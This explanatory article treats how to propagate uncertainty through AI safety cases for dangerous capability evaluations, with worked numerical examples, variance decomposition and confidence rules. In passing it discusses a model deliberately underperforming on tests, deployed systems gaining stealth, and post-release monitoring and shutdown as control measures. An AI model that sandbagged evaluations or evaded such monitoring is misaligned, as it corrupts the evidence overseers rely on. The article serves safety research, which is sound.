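# How Precisely to Measure Dangerous AI Capabilities When Other Inputs to a Safety Case Are Rough

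## What a safety case takes as inputs and how well each is known

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and researchers have recently been adapting the format to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The evidence for an AI model usually includes capability tests, which measure, for example, how often the model can break into a simulated computer network. The test score is only one of the inputs that the conclusion depends on. Others include how well the testers drew out the model's abilities, how many people would try to misuse it and how much damage each success would do. The best available estimates for some of these may be wrong by a factor of several. Capability tests take money and expert time, so evaluators have to decide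 how precise the test score needs to be when the other inputs are this rough.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case needs more than test results. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, asks for a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. AISI defines the claim for a particular training or deployment context, so a model available only through a monitored service may need a different case once anyone can download it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) reports that safety cases now feature in the safety policies of leading AI developers. Complete safety cases are still more an aim than a practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

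Researchers disagree on whether the claim should be a number. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (*Safety Cases*, 2024) want a safety case to show that the probability of a catastrophe during the deployment is below an agreed figure, such as 0.1%. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (*Safety case template for frontier AI*, 2024) word their threshold qualitatively, because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably and that a number would make the field look more rigorous than it is. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, 2024) expect any probabilities produced today to be badly calibrated. They still write the risk as a product of probabilities, because this shows which claim each piece of evidence supports.

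Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments by analogy with the reasons someone will not steal a diamond. He may be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or not the stealing kind (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). An inability argument claims that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, even with no safeguards in place. Balesni and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers were relying mainly on arguments of this type. The claim gets harder to make as models improve. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks an older safety case from Google DeepMind and argues that there are strong reasons to delete the inability branch and rely on control measures.

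Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattacks shows how an inability argument turns a broad claim into a test. It starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks that claim down into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In their worked example, a technical non-expert, with the model's help, finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. Nobody can safely test that on real infrastructure, so the evaluators use proxy tasks, which are harmless, gradable exercises whose results should track the dangerous ability. Here they use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden string from a target system. The evaluators then find out how an unaided apprentice would score and use that score as the threshold, the level at which the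 decision changes. If the model scores below it, they conclude that the risk model is of no concern.

A test of this kind is called a dangerous capability evaluation. A model that completes the tasks clearly can do them, but a failure may reflect poor testing rather than a lack of ability. The results therefore depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Testers refine the prompts, connect the model to tools and "scaffolding" (supporting software that lets it plan and act over many steps), give it more computation, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task.

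Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list what has to be true before a failed test can count as evidence of safety. For a model that already exists they name three assumptions:

1. The evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm.
2. A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones.
3. The evaluators' elicitation was adequate.

Forecasts about models nobody has trained yet depend on seven conditions. Evaluators have to anticipate the routes to harm that the next models will open up. They also have to test today's models for precursor abilities, simpler skills that should appear before the dangerous ones, and these tests need valid proxy tasks and adequate elicitation. The precursors must be true prerequisites of the dangerous abilities, and the gap in training computation between the two must be wide enough for a test to fall inside it.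 Evaluators must also track everything that feeds into capability, including data and algorithms, and be able to turn that information into accurate forecasts.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers might be able to justify the three assumptions about existing models when the concern is misuse by people. They see no way at present to justify them for a model acting on its own, since it could find routes to harm that no human evaluator would think of. They want regulators to halt development wherever a developer cannot justify its assumptions. That remedy is contentious, but the list of assumptions is useful without it, because if any of them is false, the conclusion can be wrong even when the score is accurate. Safety engineers call a specific doubt of this kind a defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* leaves open the defeater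 that scaffolding, tools and memory might give a deployed system a capacity for stealth that the tested model lacked.

### From the score to "acceptably safe"

For misuse by people, the verdict rests on at least these inputs.

| Input | What it covers | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | How often the model succeeds at the proxy tasks | Repeated test runs |
| Elicitation quality | How close the testers came to what attackers would get out of the model | Fine-tuning results, outside review, comparison with public techniques |
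| Task validity | How well the proxy tasks stand in for real attacks | Expert judgement, trials with people of known skill |
| Attackers | How many would try, and with what skill and resources | Threat intelligence, expert judgement |
| Uplift | How much the model raises a person's chance of causing harm | Experiments on people with and without the model |
| Harm | Damage per successful attack | Past incidents, expert judgement |
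| Safeguards | How much misuse refusals and monitoring would stop | Adversarial testing, monitoring after release |

How much elicitation is enough depends on which attackers the testers are trying to match. Goemans and colleagues accept a modest effort if the risk model involves unsophisticated attackers, but ask for the best known methods if it involves sophisticated ones. The European Union's AI Code of Practice is stricter. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as requiring elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and matches the capabilities of likely misusers. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is to aim for the high end of what attackers could achieve and still treat any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because techniques keep improving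 after the test. Testers who follow such a policy may well elicit more than the average attacker can today, but less than a skilled attacker could a year later.

Even with perfect elicitation, a test can mislead if it uses the wrong tasks. Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety research, uses the term construct validity to mean that high scores should correspond to strong real-world performance and low scores to weak performance. An inability argument depends on low scores corresponding to weak performance. AISI tests models on simulated corporate networks that have no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for setting off alarms. High scores on these tests could overstate the danger, because a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-defended company. A narrow set of tasks can also understate the danger if real attackers would find an approach that the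 tasks didn't allow. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control, told reporters for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results carry over to settings outside the test.

The remaining inputs depend on people whom the testers do not control. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer who wants to compare its testers with malicious actors must first work out who those actors are, what resources they have and how motivated they would be. Uplift experiments use volunteers in place of attackers, and Goemans and colleagues point out that volunteers lack real attackers' motives and practical constraints. They add that a model could increase the number of attacks as well as the skill behind them, and an experiment that measures only skill would miss the increase in number. Safeguards become an input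 when the developer makes a control argument, since an inability argument excludes them by design.

### Sampling error, bias and the uncertainty floor

More effort reduces only some kinds of uncertainty. One of these is sampling error, the part of a score's uncertainty that shrinks as testers run more tasks or attempts. One of AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, from April 2026. The next month AISI reported 6 of 10 for a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model.

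Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. By the 95% Wilson interval, a standard formula, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 60%, and 6 in 10 with one between about 31% and 83%. On these figures alone, the doubling could be luck. The newer version also completed a second network that no model had solved before, which is better evidence of a real gain. If the attempts are independent, a success rate p measured over n attempts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6, that is 15 percentage points after 10 attempts and 1.5 after 1,000.

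Bias is a consistent error in one direction, and repetition does not average it away. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities (a class of memory error) in a cybersecurity benchmark. Another team gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% with a single attempt at each. At a 5% success rate, raising the sample from 100 attempts to 10,000 cuts the standard error from about 2 percentage points to 0.2, but the original testers' score would still have been 66 points short of what the model could do. The typical error of a score is √(b² + s²/n), where b is the bias, s the spread of a single attempt and n the number of attempts. Raising n shrinks only s²/n. To reduce b, testers have to change the scaffolding,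 the tasks or the people doing the eliciting.

Some inputs have an uncertainty floor, which is the part of their uncertainty that no affordable measurement can remove. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can rule out misuse only if they are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities in a model, and a test team can hardly check whether it is better than a hostile state's hackers. Those hackers' abilities are classified, and public information supports only limited inferences about them. Running the model more times or hiring a better test team would not remove this uncertainty, because the missing information is about the attackers.

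### A running example

The following example is an invention, and no real model or developer supplied its figures. A developer wants to estimate the yearly harm from cyberattacks that people would carry out with a model it plans to release. It writes

R = A × q × E × H

where R is the harm in dollars per year, A the number of attempted attacks per year, q the success rate that the developer measured in testing, and H the harm per successful attack. E is the elicitation factor: the success rate that real attackers would reach with the model, divided by the measured rate.

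| Input | Median | Standard deviation, in powers of ten | Range that holds the true value two times in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, attempted attacks a year | 250 | 0.3 | 125 to 500 |
| q, measured success rate | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.013 to 0.032 |
| E, elicitation factor | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 to 6.3 |
| H, harm per success | $1m | 0.4 | $0.4m to $2.5m |

The true value is equally likely to be above or below the median. At the measured rate, 250 attempts would produce 5 successes. Attackers who do twice as well as the testers would succeed 10 times, so at $1m per success the median of R is $10m a year.

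The standard deviations are in powers of ten because errors in quantities like these are naturally expressed as ratios. Someone who guesses 250 attacks might easily be too high or too low by a factor of two. A standard deviation of 0.3 means that the true value is within about a factor of two of the estimate two times in three, since 10 to the power 0.3 is almost exactly 2. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that factor is about 3.2. The example assumes that the four inputs are independent and that each is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Under those assumptions, the median of the product is the product of the medians.

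Only the figure for q comes from the test itself. If its uncertainty came entirely from sampling error, a deviation of 0.2 would correspond to roughly 230 attempts with four or five successes, and four times as many attempts would halve that deviation.

E has the widest spread, and it can fall below 1 if the testers elicit more of the model's capabilities than the attackers do. This is plausible when the testers have advantages that the public lacks. Barnett and Thiergart mention access to fine-tuning and to versions of the model without safety training. On the figures above, the probability that E is below 1 is about 27%. The testers keep their advantage only while the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secure, since attackers who steal the weights have much the same advantages.

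The example leaves out three of the inputs in the earlier table. It assumes that the proxy tasks match real targets, that the attackers would fail without the model, so all the harm counts as uplift, and that no safeguards operate. Goemans and colleagues' objection to numerical thresholds applies here too, and nobody should treat $10m as a precise forecast. Their suggestions for further research include attaching probabilities to the claims in a safety case and carrying them through to the conclusion. The formula does a simple version of this, which is accurate enough for comparing the inputs with one another.

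Suppose the developer can pay for one more piece of work before it decides whether to release the model, and must choose which of the four inputs to measure better. It could run several hundred more test attempts, bring in a stronger team to elicit the model's abilities, commission a study of how many attackers there are, or collect better records of what successful attacks cost their victims.

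## How the roughest factor dominates a numerical risk estimate

To compare the four options, the developer needs to know how uncertainty in each input affects uncertainty in R. When the inputs are multiplied together and their errors are independent, the roughest input contributes far more of the uncertainty in R than most people would guess. In the running example, even knowing the test score perfectly would barely narrow the estimate of yearly harm.

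### Why the variances add

Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log R = log A + log q + log E + log H

Each term on the right has some error, and the error in log R is the sum of the four. Squaring that sum gives the four squared errors plus cross terms, such as twice the error in log A times the error in log E. If the errors are independent, the cross terms are positive as often as negative and average out to zero. Only the squared errors remain, and the average squared error of a quantity is its variance. So

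σ_R² = σ_A² + σ_q² + σ_E² + σ_H²

where σ is the spread of a quantity, meaning its standard deviation in powers of ten. The spread of R is the square root of this sum. Two spreads combine in the same way as the short sides of a right-angled triangle: if one side is much longer than the other, the hypotenuse is hardly longer than the long side. The spreads of E and q, 0.5 and 0.2, combine to 0.54.

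The standard text on the subject is the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*, from JCGM (2008), a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies. Its general formula covers any result y calculated from independent inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

u²(y) = c₁²u²(x₁) + c₂²u²(x₂) + …

Here u is a standard deviation and c is the sensitivity, or how much y changes per small unit of change in an input. The formula treats y as linear in its inputs near the best estimate, which would be a poor approximation for inputs that may be wrong by a factor of three. But JCGM points out that taking logarithms makes a product exactly linear. On the log scale, every input in the running example has a sensitivity of 1. If R grew with the square of an input, that input's sensitivity would be 2 and its spread would count double.

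JCGM applies the same formula to spreads from expert judgement and from repeated measurement. The developer can therefore combine a measured success rate with an expert estimate of the number of attackers, as long as the spread given for each reflects its real uncertainty.

### What a better measurement of each input would do

The variances of A, q, E and H are 0.09, 0.04, 0.25 and 0.16. They sum to 0.54, so the spread of R is 0.735, or a factor of about 5.4 either way. The true yearly harm would lie between $1.8m and $54m two times in three.

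If the developer spends its money on more test attempts, it needs about 920 instead of 230 to halve the spread of q. This lowers the variance of q from 0.04 to 0.01, but the spread of R only falls from 0.735 to 0.714, which gives a range of $1.9m to $52m. Even with unlimited attempts, the spread of R would be 0.707. Halving the spread of E while keeping 230 attempts would lower the spread of R to 0.594 and give a range of $2.5m to $39m.

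| Input | Its spread now | Spread of R if that is halved | Spread of R if the input is known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, attempted attacks | 0.3 | 0.687 | 0.671 |
| q, measured success rate | 0.2 | 0.714 | 0.707 |
| E, elicitation factor | 0.5 | 0.594 | 0.539 |
| H, harm per success | 0.4 | 0.648 | 0.616 |

Halving a factor's spread removes three quarters of its variance. That reduction is 0.19 for E and 0.03 for q, so halving the spread of E removes about six times as much variance. The table doesn't show what each improvement would require or whether a narrower range would change the developer's decision.

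The 230 attempts already made were more useful than another 690 would be. With only 58 attempts, the spread of q would have been about 0.4 and that of R about 0.81. These two figures are rough because 58 attempts at a 2% success rate yield only about one success on average. Going from 58 attempts to 230 lowers the spread of R by about 0.08, and going from 230 to 920 lowers it by another 0.02.

### The weakest-input claim

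If the errors in the inputs are independent, the spread of a numerical estimate cannot be smaller than the largest contribution from any single input, where an input's contribution is its spread times the estimate's sensitivity to it. This is because the square of the estimate's spread is the sum of the squared contributions, none of which can be negative. In the running example every sensitivity is 1, so the spread of R cannot be smaller than the spread of E, which is 0.5. Even if the developer learned A, q and H exactly, its range for R would still run from $3.2m to $32m.

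The total also cannot exceed √n times the largest contribution, where n is the number of inputs. For four inputs whose largest contribution is 0.5, the total is between 0.5 and 1.0, so an analyst who knows only the roughest input's contribution knows the total spread to within a factor of two.

An input can be very rough and still add little to the spread of R if R is not very sensitive to it. Suppose that attackers compete for a limited number of vulnerable companies, so that four times as many attempts only double the harm. R then grows with the square root of A, so A has a sensitivity of 0.5. If A has a spread of 0.6, it is the roughest of the four inputs, but it contributes only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the same as before. The spread of R is still 0.735, and E is still the input most worth improving. If the developer learned the other three inputs exactly, the spread of R would fall to 0.3, half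 the spread of A.

Alternative routes to the same goal have a similar effect. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) allows for such routes in its models of cyberattacks, where an attacker might get into a system by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that the two routes work independently with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The attacker then gets in with probability 0.91. If the smaller probability could be anything from 0.033 to 0.3, a ninefold range, the combined probability would only range from 0.90 to 0.93, a difference of about 3%.

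Several moderately rough inputs can also contribute more variance together than the roughest one does alone. In the running example, A, q and H together have a variance of 0.29, slightly more than the 0.25 for E. The difference can be larger in more detailed models, and Murray and colleagues report that a risk model often has tens of parameters. If an attack has ten steps, each with a success probability whose spread is 0.3, and the model has one further input with a spread of 0.5, the steps contribute a variance of 0.9 and the total spread is 1.07. Learning the roughest input exactly would lower the total spread to 0.95, whereas halving the spread of all ten steps would lower it to 0.69. If a single study could improve all ten estimates this much, it would be more useful than a study of the roughest input.

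Some of the uncertainty in such a chain may come from splitting the attack into steps. An expert's single estimate for the whole attack, based on the record of past attacks, might well be within a smaller factor of the truth than the product of ten separate guesses. Murray and colleagues leave a step whole if they think choosing its sub-steps would add more error than it removed.

### Correlated errors

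If the errors are not independent, the variance of R includes a cross term for each pair of inputs. For A and E, this term is 2ρσ_Aσ_E, where ρ is the correlation between their errors and ranges from −1 to 1.

A and E could easily be correlated. If someone publishes a better way of getting the model to carry out attacks, attackers will succeed more often, and that may attract more of them. Murray and colleagues would expect more attackers to try as the probability of success rises, but they leave this link out of their calculations for simplicity. A correlation of 0.5 adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the variance of R, raising it to 0.69. The spread of R rises to 0.83, and the range widens to between $1.5m and $68m. The correlation also makes better information about E more useful, because the developer also learns something about A. Learning E exactly would lower the spread of R from 0.83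 to 0.52.

Errors are also correlated when several estimates depend on the same measurement. JCGM gives the example of ten resistors that a laboratory calibrates against one standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, the ten have a combined uncertainty of 1 ohm. The formula for independent errors would give 0.32 ohm, which is wrong because any error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction.

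Like the error in the standard resistor, an error in the elicitation factor E can affect many results at once. Suppose the developer adds up the harm from ten attack scenarios, each like the running example, with its own A, q and H but the same E. Errors in the other inputs partly cancel in the sum, but the error in E does not. E accounts for a little under half of the variance in one scenario, but roughly four fifths of the variance in the sum of ten. Murray and colleagues expect something similar in their own risk models. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every risk estimate that relies on the tests comes out too low. Murray and colleagues have not yet added the probability of this happening to their risk models, but they predict that it "would dominate any other parameter" once it is added.

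When errors in the inputs move in opposite directions, the total uncertainty can be smaller than that of the roughest input. Suppose the developer hires a stronger team to attack the same test targets and estimates E by dividing that team's success rate by q. If q is too high, E will be too low by the same factor, and the errors cancel in q × E, which equals the stronger team's rate. If that rate has a spread of 0.1 and q has a spread of 0.2, E has a spread of 0.22, but q × E has a spread of only 0.1. More attempts by the original testers would therefore not improve R. JCGM suggests handling such correlations by rewriting the calculation so that whatever the inputs have in common becomes a separate input. Here the developer would replace q and E with the stronger team's rate and a new factor for any remaining gap between that team and real attackers.

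### Worst-case ranges

Some analysts prefer interval arithmetic, which avoids assumptions about independence. They give each input a lower and an upper limit, then calculate the result with all inputs at their lower limits and again with all at their upper limits. On the log scale, the widths add in full. With the two-in-three ranges as limits, the total width in the running example is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, a factor of 25 either way, so R ranges from $0.4m to $250m.

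The top of that range assumes that all four inputs are at their upper limits together. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four are that high or higher is about 1 in 1,600. R would still exceed $250m about 3% of the time, because one or two very high inputs can make up for ordinary values of the others. If each input's limits were wide enough to contain the true value 95% of the time, the worst-case range would stretch from $18,000 to $5.5bn, which is too wide to guide a decision.

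Adding widths also makes extra test attempts look more useful than they are. Halving the spread of q lowers the total width from 1.4 to 1.3, while halving the spread of E instead lowers it to 1.15, so narrowing E appears two and a half times as effective as narrowing q. Under the root-sum-of-squares rule, it is nearly seven times as effective at reducing the spread of R.

JCGM opposes deliberately overstating uncertainty to be safe. Overstatement can cause problems of its own, such as leading people to buy needlessly expensive instruments, and a maximum error cannot go into the root-sum-of-squares formula, which needs standard deviations. But interval arithmetic is the right method when all the errors move together, because at a correlation of +1, JCGM's own formula adds the uncertainties in full. It also suits a regulator who wants a guarantee and has firm limits to work with. It is hard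 to see what firm upper limit E could have other than 100%, the maximum for any success rate.

### Simulation for more complicated models

Because attackers' success rate cannot exceed 100%, even the running example is not quite a simple product. The median of q × E is 0.04 there, and q × E exceeds 1 less than 0.5% of the time, so the developer can ignore the problem. Had the measured rate been 0.4, the median would have been 0.8, and q × E would have exceeded 1 in 43% of cases. In that case, capping the success rate at 1 lowers the spread of R from 0.735 to about 0.61, because raising E further has no effect once attackers always succeed.

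Analysts usually handle ceilings, alternative routes and other complications by Monte Carlo simulation. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a supplement to the JCGM guide, gives a procedure that comes down to four steps:

1. Draw a random value for every input from its distribution, using a joint distribution for any inputs that are not independent.
2. Calculate the result from those values.
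3. Repeat many times and sort the results.
4. Read off the average, the standard deviation and the range that holds, say, 95% of the results.

More draws reduce the simulation's numerical error but not the uncertainty in its inputs, so the risk estimate remains just as uncertain. In the running example, the average of the draws would be about $42m, four times the median, because a few very bad outcomes raise it.

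Murray and colleagues use simulation to combine estimates from several experts. In each draw, they take every parameter from the same expert. If they mixed experts at random, they would lose the correlation between one expert's estimates, such as when someone is pessimistic about every step of an attack.

### Each input's share of the uncertainty

Analysts often summarise these effects with variance-based sensitivity indices, also called Sobol indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of an input X for a result Y is

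S = Var(mean of Y given X) / Var(Y)

To calculate the index for an input X, an analyst fixes X at one value, averages Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of X. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of Y. It equals the fraction by which the variance of Y would fall, on average, if the analyst learned X exactly.

For log R, which is a sum of independent terms, each index is the input's variance divided by 0.54. For R in dollars, the inputs interact, because a high E does more damage when A is also high. An input's total index therefore includes its own effect and every interaction it takes part in. It is the average fraction of the variance that would remain if all the other inputs were known.

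| Input | Share of variance in log R | First-order index for R in dollars | Total index for R in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 4% | 40% |
| q | 7% | 1% | 20% |
| E | 46% | 17% | 78% |
| H | 30% | 8% | 61% |

The first-order indices for dollars add up to only 30%, and interactions between inputs account for the rest of the variance. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction is counted once for every input in it. The inputs rank in the same order in all three columns, from E at the top to q at the bottom. The log scale suits a developer who wants to know by what factor its estimate might be wrong. In dollars, rare and extreme outcomes account for most of the variance. Murray and colleagues propose a sensitivity analysis of the upper end of the risk, to find the parameter whose uncertainty raises it most.

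### When the spreads are themselves guesses

Nobody measured the spread of 0.5 for E. If that figure is a guess, the ranking may be only a guess too.

Part of the ranking depends on the spread assumed for E. With a spread of 0.3 for E, the variances sum to 0.38 and the spread of R is 0.616. H now accounts for 42% of the variance, A and E for 24% each, and q for 11%. The developer would do best to collect better records of what attacks cost their victims, and a stronger elicitation team would be no better justified than a study of attackers.

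The low rank of q is much more robust. Even if the developer knew E exactly, q would account for only 14% of the remaining variance. If the spreads of A, E and H were all half as large as the developer thought, q's share would be 24%, but quadrupling the number of attempts would still lower the spread of R only from 0.41 to 0.37. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that more attempts are a poor use of resources without knowing which of the other options is best.

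Judged spreads may also be too narrow. An expert who is 90% sure that E lies between 0.3 and 13 implies a spread of 0.5. If that expert's 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time, the spread is about 1.2, using the conversion factors in JCGM's guide, and q's share falls to 2%. To curb overconfidence, Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence.

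JCGM defends estimating a spread by judgement on the grounds that measured spreads are uncertain too. A standard deviation calculated from ten observations is itself uncertain by about 24%, and one from fifty by 10%, so a well-informed judgement can be as reliable as a small sample. This defence works better for a laboratory instrument with a long record than for E, because few people have seen enough real attacks to judge E well. JCGM also advises getting more data when an input known only by its limits contributes much of the total uncertainty. For E, even a small study could be useful, because it would test the spread as well as the central estimate.

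If the formula leaves out a route to harm, no choice of spreads for its factors can account for that route, so the true harm could still lie far outside the calculated range.

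## How the weakest claim limits confidence in an argument

A developer either has or hasn't considered every route to harm, so uncertainty about this can only be expressed as a level of confidence, not as a range in powers of ten. Many safety cases consist mostly of claims like this. For example, an inability argument needs valid proxy tasks and adequate elicitation as well as a low score. If every claim has to hold, the conclusion can be no more certain than the weakest of them. The strongest argument matters most when a developer offers several separate arguments for the same conclusion.

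### Confidence in a claim

Confidence in a claim is someone's degree of belief that it is true, expressed as a probability. It differs from any probability in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give the example of 95% confidence that a system's reliability is better than 99.9%, where the 95% is about the argument rather than the system.

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and checking safety cases. Reviewers first check that each step of the argument follows logically and that the evidence is good enough. They then search for defeaters and resolve each one by finding a convincing answer, changing the system or accepting a small remaining risk. Until they resolve a defeater, they treat the claim it affects, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported. They assign probabilities only after these steps, beginning with the claims that rest directly on evidence.

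Some of these claims are nearly certain. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggest a confidence of 1 for the claim that a model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice during the evaluation, because the claim follows directly from the result.

### Three rules for claims that must all hold

Suppose the developer in the running example wants to conclude that attackers using the model would succeed in at most 24% of their attempts. It claims that the model's true success rate on the test tasks is at most 4%, and that real attackers would reach at most six times that rate. With the spreads given earlier for q and E, it is 93% confident in the first claim and 83% confident in the second.

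The product rule multiplies the confidences:

c = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

This gives 77%. The rule assumes that the claims are independent, meaning that learning one is true would not change anyone's confidence in the others.

The sum of doubts is more cautious. The doubt in a claim, d, is 1 minus the confidence in it. The probability that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the doubts, so

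c ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here the doubts are 7% and 17%, which leaves 76% confidence in the argument. This figure is exact if no two claims can be false together, and too low otherwise. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the rule's assumptions, but the lower bound holds even if the claims are not independent.

The philosopher John Pollock defended a third rule, that the conclusion of a deductive argument is as well supported as its weakest premise. This gives 83%. Pollock did not regard degrees of support as probabilities, and applying his rule to probabilities usually gives too high a figure. For example, two coin tosses each have a 50% chance of heads, but the chance of two heads is 25%. For probabilities, the rule is exact only if the other claims are true whenever the weakest one is.

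The probability that all the claims are true therefore lies between the sum-of-doubts figure and the confidence in the weakest claim. If the developer ran enough further attempts to be certain of its first claim, all three rules would give 83%. Only better evidence about elicitation could then raise the figure.

### A fragment of a cyber safety case

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to Goemans and colleagues' template for a cyber inability argument. One branch of the template concerns attacks of a kind that nobody has seen before. Evaluators cannot test for these, so Goemans and colleagues proposed watching for them after release. Barrett and colleagues expanded this branch and calculated confidence for a small part of it. The conclusion of that part is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. It depends on three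 claims:

1. Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
2. The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
3. The developer takes the model offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

Each of the three claims has a piece of evidence and a side-claim, which is a condition that must hold for the evidence to count. For the third claim, the evidence is a successful test of the shutdown procedure, and the side-claim is that the test resembled real conditions. One more side-claim, that the three stages follow one another without delay, applies to the whole fragment. Barrett and colleagues gave invented values to these seven components.

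| Part of the fragment | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision of the safety case | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No delay between stages | none | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2 in one place. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so subtracting their sum from 1 would give −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues replace with zero. The weakest-premise rule would give 0.6.

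Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the whole fragment. If all seven components have the same confidence, the product rule requires 0.95 to the power 1/7, or 99.27%, for each. Under the sum of doubts, each component can have a seventh of the 5% doubt, which requires 99.29% confidence. The two results are close because, when doubts are this small, two claims are very rarely false together. A full safety case would have many more components, and with 70, each would need about 99.93%.

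99.3% confidence in a claim about what executives would do in an emergency would be hard to justify. An assessor who is right 99.3% of the time makes about one mistake in 140 judgements, so distinguishing them from an assessor who is right 98% of the time would take several hundred comparable judgements with known outcomes.

Barrett and colleagues tried a cheaper source of estimates, a panel of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave the instances different expert roles and had them revise their forecasts over several rounds. For seven of the template's eight defeaters, the panel estimated a 62% to 73% probability that the doubt was justified. Across ten repeated runs, the estimates had standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points, several times the 0.7 points of doubt that each component could have. Even if the runs had agreed closely, they could all have been wrong.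 On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, Barrett and colleagues found the panel better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. This is encouraging for rough estimates, but 100 general questions cannot establish 99.3% accuracy on questions about cyberattacks.

### Where a gain in confidence helps most

Under the product rule, raising one confidence cᵢ by a small amount δ raises the total c by δ × c/cᵢ, so the gain is largest for the weakest claim. In the fragment, adding 0.1 to the 0.6 for detection evidence raises the total by 0.029, while adding 0.1 to the 0.9 for revision evidence raises it by 0.019. The first gain is 1.5 times the second because 0.9 is 1.5 times 0.6. If confidence in every claim is above 99%, the ratio between any two gains is close to 1, and it hardly matters which claim improves.

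Under the sum of doubts, every claim counts equally, since raising confidence in any claim reduces the total doubt by the same amount. The calculated confidence may not change, though. It would still be zero if the total doubt in the fragment fell from 1.5 to 1.4. Under the weakest-premise rule, improving a claim helps only while it is the weakest. Raising the detection evidence from 0.6 to 0.7 would help, but beyond that the developer would also have to improve the shutdown side-claim, which starts at 0.7.

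But equal gains in confidence may not take equal effort. A study that halves the doubt in a claim will achieve much more if the claim is weak, because there is more doubt to remove. Halving the doubt in the detection evidence raises its confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 and the total under the product rule from 0.17 to 0.23. Halving the doubt in the revision evidence raises the total only to 0.18. The gain from improving the weaker claim is now about six times as large under the product rule, and four times as large under the sum of doubts.

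Barrett and colleagues make a similar comparison between two defeaters. The first is that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks, and the second is that executives might not follow the shutdown procedure under pressure. On their figures, refuting the first would raise the total to 0.25, and refuting the second would raise it to 0.20. They use these gains in a score for deciding which defeaters to investigate first.

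### Alternative arguments for the same conclusion

Suppose a developer has two arguments that a release is safe. The first is that the model cannot carry out serious attacks, and the second is that its safeguards would stop anyone who tried. The developer's confidence is 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and either would be enough. If the arguments are independent, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so confidence in the conclusion is 0.95. In general, the doubts multiply:

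d = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

Raising confidence in the first argument by one percentage point now removes 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of the doubt, while the same gain in the second removes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The gain in the stronger argument removes five times as much doubt because improving one argument only matters if the other fails, and the weaker argument fails half the time.

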